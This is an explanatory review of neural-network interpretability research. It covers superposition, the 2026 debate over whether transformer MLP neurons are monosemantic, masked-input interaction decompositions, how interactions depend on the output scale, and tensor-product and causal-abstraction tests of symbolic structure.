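Even if concepts can lie in any direction, there is a reason to expect them in single units. An activation function applied to each unit separately makes concepts interact when they share units, as in the tanh example, but not when each concept has its own unit. ReLU can even introduce a concept that was absent from its input. With the same patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), it turns the second concept alone, (1, −1), into (1, 0), which contains each concept at strength 0.5.

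Transformers also have a residual stream, to which no such function applies. It is a shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Apart from details of normalisation, rotating the whole stream and adjusting all the weights that read from or write to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The axes of the stream therefore have no special status, unlike those of the hidden units in the blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

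Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP hidden units, at least in well-trained models without spare capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the stream. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, the stream contains 5,120 numbers, while the MLP blocks have about 1.6 million hidden units in all.

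### The dispute of 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car concept seemed to be hidden among dog units. On re-examination, no later unit read out that combination of units. Cammarata now attributes InceptionV1's incoherent late layers to an architecture that learned badly and to weak tools for inspecting it. With an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

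For language models, Cammarata's main evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each hidden unit in such a model computes two weighted sums, g and u, and adds SiLU(g) × u times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Since u can have either sign, a unit can push the stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata counts these positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In a model of this size, 2–4% is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

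The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations. A unit for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and steam engines. Another unit first responded to the letters "iy", then during training to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and argues that it differs from arbitrary packing because each step has an understandable link to the one before. The distinction is fair, but a symbolic description of this unit would still need a list of alternatives, because no single condition covers them all.

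The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' hidden values to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then traced what drove each unit and what later parts of the model did with its output, and grouped these roles into modes. Most units had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others, though they concede that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

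They also had AI agents write a short description of each unit and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used them to predict whether a unit would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated values based on them repaired 73% of the damage from deleting a unit, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- Text written to match them activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

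The tests require much more than finding a pattern in the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and the second measures an effect on the model. The first is easier to pass than it seems, because random text is usually unrelated to the description. A description such as "ships" could pass even if the unit responded only to sinking ships. The simulation also applies to strong activations, which affect the model most but are the easiest to describe.

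In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, examine both what makes a unit fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the unit has two unrelated jobs, but it adds the same concept in both cases. An automated description of its inputs failed to mention that concept. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

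This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a unit can respond to many unrelated situations and still contribute only one thing in each. But it is relevant to rules, because "If the text is about John the Ripper or the fourth Gospel, add 'John'" is a valid rule even though its condition looks odd. Shone and Dunlap also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, although these generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

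In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the descriptions are useful. Units chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many units, so its advantage suggests that some of the information lies in patterns that no single unit captures.

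Single units may also be enough to explain some narrow abilities. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, begin with Smolensky's point that concepts need not align with units, then show that MLP units give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 units control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

Explaining everything a model does takes far more units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai, applies the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more units for each token, but these made up a smaller share of their total.

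| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active units rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the units received them. A unit can have one clear function even if the model needs 286,000 such units to process a word, so none of this contradicts the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

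*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that both Goodfire studies depend on which prompts the researchers sample, whereas one purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in situations nobody has sampled. Rules extracted from small networks had the same weakness, since their fidelity could drop on unusual cases.

Even if every unit had a perfectly clear meaning, the connections between units would not be readable. One unit influences a later one through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how much the first unit's output vector overlaps with the second unit's input weights. In a crowded stream, unrelated vectors also overlap, like "dog" and "apple" in the pentagon. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these connections interference weights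 if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone who reads rules directly from the weights might find "if dog, then apple" although the two concepts never interact in practice. Turner and colleagues also maintain that units are polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on context, so the disagreement about units remains open.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

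Some concepts don't fit a single unit or direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. If the circle of days has radius 1 and Monday is at 0°, each following day is about 51° further round. Tuesday and Sunday then both have the value 0.62 along Monday's direction, so a second direction is needed to tell them apart. Moving three days ahead is a rotation of about 154°, which takes Tuesday to Friday and Saturday to Tuesday.

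A sparse autoencoder can give each day of the week its own feature, but a list of seven features omits the order of the days, which the circle represents. The same happens with quantities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that a model deciding where to break a line of text represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve. Separate features cover separate stretches of that curve.

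Circular features are evidence against the idea that every concept has one direction, but they can still be described symbolically. Seven points and a rotation exactly describe counting days, and do so more briefly than a table of 49 sums. Circular features are also consistent with much of the linear representation hypothesis. A note from Anthropic separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, for instance by adding up, and describes the second as much more important. Circular features can still add up in this way, because a circle lies in a plane and the model can add a point in that plane to the patterns of other concepts.

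### How much of a network anyone has explained

Finding many meaningful units or directions in a network is still far from explaining it completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes attempts at the Alignment Research Center to understand small recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Their standard for understanding is much stricter than a plausible label for each unit. Small networks may also be harder to describe per parameter, because they have little room to give each concept its own unit.

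Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving and already support some of the company's monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Their translations describe a hidden state in words but don't give the rules by which the network computes the next one.

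## Whether outputs split into a few combinations of inputs

A network's output may have a short description in terms of its inputs even if nobody can explain its hidden units. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has looked for such descriptions in more than 20 papers. The group masks parts of an input, records how the output changes, and attributes the output to combinations of parts that have an effect only when they appear together. It calls these combinations symbolic concepts.

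### From masked inputs to effects

One of the group's examples is the sentence "he is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose a network's score for "beginner" is 0 when both words are masked, 0.2 when only "green" is visible, 0.1 when only "hand" is visible, and 2.5 when both are. The words' separate effects add up to 0.3, which leaves a joint effect of 2.2.

In general, let v(T) be the output when the variables in the set T are visible and all others are masked. A variable may be a word, an image region or a column of a table. The effect of a combination S is

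I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The output for any masked input is then the sum of I(S) over all combinations whose variables are all visible.

This decomposition is exact for every function, because each effect is defined as whatever the smaller combinations leave unexplained. With n variables, the formula turns 2^n outputs into 2^n effects. It would match a table of random numbers just as exactly, so we can't conclude anything about the network from the exact match.

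The effects also depend on what replaces a masked variable. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If masking sets an input to 0, the pair has an effect of 1 and neither input has an effect alone. If masking sets an input to 0.5, the pair has an effect of 0.25, each input alone has an effect of 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is a constant.

### Four requirements for a real concept

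In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang accept that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" and propose four requirements that real concepts should meet. For any one input, only a few combinations should noticeably affect the output. The same combinations should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task. Each combination should consistently push the network either towards a category or away from it.

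Li and Zhang tested fully connected networks on tic-tac-toe boards and wifi signal strengths, image classifiers on handwritten digits, faces and birds, and two networks for three-dimensional shapes such as motorbikes. They measured the output as the log-odds of the correct category and called an effect salient if it was more than 5% as large as the strongest.

Each input had about 20 to 80 salient effects. With a stricter threshold of 10%, a list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered more than 60–80% of the salient effects in a category. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient combinations were also salient in another network, and the overlap was greater for stronger effects. Randomly chosen sets of combinations usually overlapped by less than 5%. On average, a combination pushed the output in its more common direction more than 80% of the time; the minimum possible is 50%.

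The random comparison is lenient. With ten variables, 83% of all combinations contain at least four variables, so random sets consist mostly of large combinations. If two networks both rely mainly on single variables and pairs, their lists will overlap far more than random sets do, even if the networks have little else in common. Random sets with the same mix of sizes would be a fairer comparison.

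Li and Zhang also looked for cases in which the requirements fail. When they gave some training examples random labels, or added noise to the inputs, the combinations recurred less often and their effects on the output were less consistent. The decomposition remained exact in both cases, which confirms that the formula alone doesn't guarantee the requirements are met. In a third case, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red. Networks trained on these pictures had only weak effects from larger combinations of image regions, and Li and Zhang count this as a failure to learn symbolic concepts. But "blue means bird" is itself a short rule, so a network that follows it can be described symbolically even without strong effects from larger combinations.

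### When the effects must be few

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has relatively few salient effects under three conditions:

- No combination of more than M variables has an effect.
- The average output never falls as more variables become visible. The average covers all ways of showing the same number of variables, so revealing one particular word may still lower the output.
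- The average output doesn't collapse when variables are masked. With m′ variables visible, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of salient effects of each size grows no faster than a power of n, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The limit also depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel. If they cancel almost completely, the averages give little information about the individual effects, and the limit becomes too high to be useful.

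Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models with up to seven billion parameters, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The average output rose steadily for 84.5% to 89.9% of sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models had about 30 to 50 salient effects per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. The theorem's limit averaged 184 to 293 effects, so for ten words it rules out only about three quarters of the possible effects. Sentences that violated the second condition had more effects, but still only 43 to 80.

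Ren and colleagues also list functions with many effects. One is parity, whose average output doesn't rise steadily as more inputs become visible. Another is a large "or", such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches. If any of ten patches is enough, all 1,023 combinations of patches have an effect of 1 or −1, because each larger combination corrects the double counting in the smaller ones. Both functions can be described in one line in a suitable language.

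### Which vocabulary makes the list short

The group later added "or" effects, which are present when at least one variable in a combination is visible. The ten-patch rule then needs only one term. But there are now about twice as many effects as outputs, so many lists of effects fit the same outputs, and the method picks one that minimises the total size of the effects. This fitting partly explains why the lists are short, since *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), another of the group's papers, reports that its optimised extraction yields fewer strong "and" effects than the plain formula.

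Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied this method to image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 strongest effects reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. However, 100 terms are many for ten variables, enough to include all 10 single effects, all 45 pairs, and 45 other effects. Each set of rules also describes masked versions of only one input. For photographs, the rules cover only ten selected regions, while the rest of the picture stays visible.

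In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) independently found that a few interactions drive the outputs of language models, for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, their method identifies the pair "never fails", whereas methods that score each word separately count both words as positive. SPEX avoids the "and" formula because it amplifies noise. That formula calculates the effect of a ten-variable combination by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the typical error in the effect is 32 times that of a single output.

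Kang and colleagues instead use a Fourier transform, in which each term depends on whether an odd or even number of the variables in a combination are masked. Expressing the parity of ten inputs this way takes one term and a constant, compared with 1,023 of Zhang's "and" effects. An "and" of ten inputs is a single effect in Zhang's method but takes 1,024 Fourier terms of equal magnitude.

Language models' outputs can be described by short lists in both vocabularies, probably because the models rely mainly on small combinations of inputs. An "and" of two variables, for example, needs only four Fourier terms. Evidence that the combinations are small is therefore more robust than evidence for any particular list of rules. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also found that when a combination had one of the strongest effects, over 80% of the combinations made by removing one variable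 from it did too.

### What different language models share

If the effects are real concepts, different language models should share them. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same text in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* and compared the effects behind their predictions of the same next word. On average, the models shared only 2 to 22 effects, while 58 to 78 were not shared. But the shared effects were stronger, involved fewer words and cancelled each other out less. Among the more advanced models tested, the shared effects accounted for 61% to 77% of the net prediction score.

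The unshared effects largely cancel each other, and Lou and colleagues compare them to noise. If they are noise, most of the "concepts" on a model's list aren't concepts. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. The copies had in common more than 70% of the total strength of single-variable effects, but only 33% of the total strength of six-variable combinations. Large combinations also grew stronger when the network began to overfit, that is, to fit peculiarities of its training examples.

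The method uses only a network's outputs, so even shared effects describe only behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effects to the whole network, not to particular units, and concede that other representations are possible. Butler and colleagues similarly distinguish which input combinations matter from how the model computes with them.

### One unit with and without an "and" rule

The list of effects also depends on the scale of the output. Take a single logistic unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

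y = logistic(4a + 4b − 6)

The size of a joint effect depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a network with two inputs, a and b, outputs a probability of 0.002 when both are off, 0.119 when one is on and 0.881 when both are on. The joint effect of a and b is 0.881 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.002, or about 0.645, which looks like a strong "and" rule. On the log-odds scale, the same outputs are −6, −2, −2 and 2, and the joint effect is 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0, because each input adds 4 whether or not the other is on.

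Changing only the bias changes the apparent rule:

| Bias | Both off | One on | Both on | Joint effect on output | Joint effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.645 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 | −0.645 | 0 |

The first unit resembles "and", the last resembles "or", and the middle one appears to have no interaction. On the log-odds scale, all three add up the inputs with the same weights and differ only in their thresholds, so the interactions disappear. Rescaling can also create an interaction. If the output is 0.1 with neither input, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, the interaction is 0 on the original scale but −0.50 on the log-odds scale.

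The number of concepts in a network therefore also depends on the scale used to measure its output. For logistic(4a + 4b + 4c − 10), the log-odds scale gives three salient effects, one for each input. The output scale gives four different ones, the three pairs and the triple, because the effects of single inputs fall below Li and Zhang's 5% threshold. The difference is much larger for a saturated unit that is on when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are on. It has ten equal effects on the log-odds scale, but its output, which is practically 0 or 1, splits into 638 effects of about 1 or more in size.

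Log-odds are a reasonable choice for a network that ends in a logistic unit because they undo the final squashing function, but they leave any squashing in the hidden layers in place. For example, if the log-odds of a network's answer are 10·logistic(4a + 4b − 6) − 5, the joint effect of a and b on the log-odds scale is 6.45, even though the network ranks the inputs exactly as 4a + 4b does.

With more than two possible answers, converting logits to log-odds can itself create interactions. Zhang and colleagues allow the output to be either the log-odds or the logit, which is the number that the softmax function receives for each answer. Suppose three answers have the logits 0, 4a and 4b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. None of these logits contains an interaction between a and b, but the log-odds of the first answer contain an interaction of 2.65.

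### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Psychologists face the same problem when they infer mental processes from test scores or reaction times. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100 km journey. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so whether the starting speed matters depends on whether the change is measured in speed or in time.

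As Geoffrey Loftus explained in 1978, an order-preserving rescaling can remove such an interaction unless the interaction is a crossover, in which one factor's effect changes direction depending on the other factor. Exclusive-or is a crossover, and its joint effect in the hand-built network is −1.97 on the output scale and −19.6 on the log-odds scale. The joint effect stays negative under every order-preserving rescaling, because both outputs for unequal inputs remain above both outputs for equal inputs.

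A crossover can still be too small to matter. When every weight and bias in that network is divided by ten, the network answers "no" to every input, and the joint effect is only −0.024.

An exact "and", with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, is a borderline case. Any strictly increasing rescaling keeps the first three outputs equal and the fourth above them, so the joint effect remains. If the outputs for one active input are even slightly above 0, some rescaling can remove the joint effect. A logistic unit never outputs exactly 0, so some rescaling can always remove the joint effect from its "and", however saturated the unit is.

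Geneticists use the same formula to study how mutations combine. In *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017) worked out when the ranking of outputs alone proves an interaction. For two yes-or-no inputs, 16 of the 24 possible rankings prove one, and all 16 contain a crossover. For three inputs, one labels each of the eight outputs odd or even, by the number of inputs that were on, and counts the labels from the highest output to the lowest. The ranking proves a three-way interaction exactly when the count of one label never falls below the count of the other, which happens in 40% of rankings.

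With more inputs, an interaction can remain under every order-preserving rescaling of the output, even if no input raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. Such a rescaling can reduce the output to separate effects of its inputs only if a single order-preserving unit could compute it. No such unit can compute Williams's example, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", so some interaction remains on every scale.

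## Replacing and editing hidden states to test a symbolic account

Experiments that change a hidden state can show whether a network uses the information its units contain, which cannot be learned from listing input combinations or observing hidden units.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Observing a hidden layer tests only the first condition.

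An intervention test must predict a specific change in the output, because almost any large disturbance alters a network's output. If a symbolic account is right, changing the pattern for "spy" into the pattern for "astronaut" should produce the same output as replacing "spy" with "astronaut" in the input sentence.

### Replacing an encoding with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether ordinary networks develop tensor product representations, although nobody designed them to. Smolensky, who proposed these sums of filler-role products in 1990, is one of the co-authors. Their method, DISCOVER, applies to networks with an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector into the output. Their first example is a GRU network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z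 becomes Z M Q. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles, for example letters and their positions.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix W and a vector b until W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each training input.
3. Feed the equation's vectors for new inputs to the network's own decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

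The last step matters because two vectors can be numerically close and still differ in a way that affects the decoder. The fitting in step 2 uses only the encoder's vectors, so it can't adjust the equation to produce the right outputs.

A tensor product equation can easily fail to describe a network's hidden states. If the roles are left-to-right positions, replacing Q with V at the start of a list must shift the vector by the same amount whatever the other letters are, a property that an arbitrary code would not have.

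McCoy and colleagues compared five sets of roles. The table gives the role of M in the list Q M Z C under each.

| Roles | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

The neighbour roles are those of Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model. The bag of words records which letters occur but not their order.

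Each network copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved letters from the two ends. It had one of four architectures: a feedforward network, a GRU, a transformer, or a transformer whose decoder could read only one of the encoder's vectors. An ordinary transformer can keep each letter in a separate vector, but this bottleneck forces the encoder to combine the letters in one. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, and fitted all five sets of roles to each network.

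Bidirectional roles worked in every case, with average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. The bag of words always did poorly. The neighbour roles always did worse than the bidirectional roles despite having far more parameters, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the good fits. Left-to-right roles generally worked better for copying, and right-to-left roles for reversing.

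The equation is also far smaller than a lookup table. The bidirectional equation has about 26,600 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them in W, while a lookup table would need an entry for each of the roughly 321 million possible lists.

A GRU computes its hidden values with squashing functions (the logistic function and tanh), whereas the equation only multiplies and adds. The trained GRUs' vectors may therefore contain distortions like the one tanh caused in the pattern for John, but leaving them out almost never changed the output.

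The fit was worse for networks that sorted letters alphabetically. Input order is irrelevant to this task, so the bag of words now worked reasonably well. But the best set of roles averaged only 0.935 for the GRU and 0.871 for the ordinary transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks either have only a rough tensor product structure or use untested roles.

### From letters to language models

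A language model produces a vector for every token in every layer, so it has no single encoding of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vectors for the full stop at the end might serve as one. They took these vectors from five layers of seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from them.

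The separate transformer perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both from the models' own vectors and from fitted vectors with the roles subject, verb and object. It usually reconstructed more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns correctly, and did about as well from fitted vectors with bidirectional roles. For sentences with more varied grammar, it usually reproduced more than half word for word. On these sentences, roles based on position worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the transformer had to produce a parse instead of the words.

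With these varied sentences, the fitted vectors often worked better than the real ones, even though the separate transformer had trained only on real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have a symbolic structure with imperfections, and that the equation removes them. But the equation removes everything that words and positions can't predict, which need not be imperfection, since the model may use it for something other than recalling the sentence.

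These reconstructions don't show that a language model uses the structure, because a newly trained network read them. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS more strictly on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and changing English sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for all the text that varied between questions, and the model then wrote its answer using the replacements.

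The best roles depended on the task. They included "second number in the expression" and "adjective describing the object". Each token's vector also had to contain the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that combines its own position with the position of "helped". With these roles, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on all six tasks.

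However, accuracy doesn't fully measure fidelity. GPT-OSS normally solved 76% of the syllogisms. If it also solved 76% with fitted vectors, the two sets of answers might agree on only 52% of the questions. On most of the other tasks, the model's accuracy was above 96%, so equal accuracy with fitted vectors would allow little disagreement.

The equation is also less compact here than it looks, because translating its short description in terms of words and roles into the model's vectors requires a large matrix, W. With 100 numbers per filler and 50 per role, W maps 5,000 products to the 2,880 values of a GPT-OSS vector, so it contains 14.4 million numbers per layer.

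### Changing one word or one position

Because a tensor product representation is a sum, one can edit a single part by subtraction and addition:

vector for (Q, M, Z) − (Z in third place) + (U in third place) ≈ vector for (Q, M, U)

The first vector comes from the network, and the two terms in brackets come from the fitted equation. The edit can change every number in the vector, so it doesn't require any single unit to stand for a letter or a position. If the network reverses lists, its output should change from Z M Q to U M Q.

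Such edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which Python function the code calls | 95% |
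| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits that move words are a stronger test of structure, because the words stay the same and only their roles change. Moving "polite" to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model respond as if the economists were polite.

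McCoy and colleagues also repeated the edits on only the word's own vectors, without changing its traces in later tokens. Replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving one worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly in its own vectors, while structure is spread over the sentence.

A moved adjective changes both its place in the word order and its grammatical role. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues paired edits such as these:

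- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they change the grammar in different ways. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. With prepositional phrases, the right edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses, the wrong edit sometimes succeeded much more often, in one case 61% of the time. GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical structure, but its vectors appear to mix that structure with word order.

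### Combinations left out of the fit

The equation could also fit well if the network had an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "C in third place", and added these vectors up. With enough dimensions, the equation could match each vector separately, even though the network had no general rule for combining letters with places. Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy connectionist machine had the same weakness.

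To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the equation, such as C in third place, and then checked whether it could predict the vectors for lists containing them. If the equation can't determine the positions of n letters, the best strategy is to guess their order, which has a 1/n! chance of being right, or one in six for three letters.

One test of this reasoning used two networks with known encoders. One encoder was a tensor product, and the other assigned a separate random vector to each combination of role and filler. When the fit included every combination, the equation worked for both networks. When the fit left some out, the equation still worked for the tensor product but failed completely for the other network. High accuracy on combinations included in the fit is therefore not enough to show that roles and fillers combine systematically.

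Most of the trained networks passed this harder test. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the transformer that interleaved letters. During tuning, the arithmetic fit reached an accuracy of at most 0.43 with two withheld numbers, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Success often depended on a penalty that stops the fit from using more dimensions than it needs. For sentences in three of the language models, this penalty raised accuracy on withheld combinations from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90.

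The networks themselves had already trained on lists with C in third place, so the test concerns how they encode familiar combinations. It doesn't test whether they can handle new ones, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. Other researchers have often found that networks handle new combinations badly. For example, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes.

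### What the equation doesn't determine

In 2019, McCoy and co-workers used DISCOVER on recurrent networks and models that encode sentences, with roles that the experimenter supplied. In 2020, Soulos and co-workers extended it to find roles by itself and introduced the editing method. The 2026 study returns to supplied roles to separate how a network represents structure from which structure it represents. This limits the method to tasks for which someone can guess the roles.

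An equation that fits may also include distinctions the network doesn't use. If a network records only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles can fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-to-right position. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that they found a tensor product that works, not that it is the simplest one. Several other schemes for combining vectors are special cases of their equation, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between those schemes.

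Finally, the equation describes finished vectors but not how a network's nonlinear layers produce them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. The equation also doesn't explain how later layers turn the vectors into answers.

Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the processing instead, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama 3 model sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed rules such as "the third token repeats the first", and traced its answers to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads in early layers converted tokens into something like variables, based on which tokens were the same. Heads in middle layers continued the pattern of variables, and heads in later layers retrieved the token that the next variable stood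 for.

Ablating (disabling) these heads made the model worse at the task. This is evidence that the model needs them, but it doesn't show what they compute. To determine that, Yang and colleagues relied on other evidence, including experiments that transferred the heads' activity between sequences in which the same tokens played different roles.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a general framework for comparing a network with a symbolic algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, change both in corresponding ways, and check whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output.

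Geiger and colleagues use a task from psychology in which one has to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two stars, because both pairs match, and for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because neither pair does. It is "no" for two circles and a star with a moon, because only the first pair matches. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a last step that compares them.

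They describe a hand-built network that implements this algorithm. For inputs of 0 or 1, its first hidden layer contains

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two hidden units have equal values exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives the hidden values 0, 0, 1, 0 and the answer "no", because only the first pair matches. Suppose we replace the first two hidden values with 1 and 0, taken from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), in which the first pair differs. The hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the answer should change to "yes", because the hidden values now represent both pairs as different. Setting the algorithm's first variable to "different" changes its answer in the same way.

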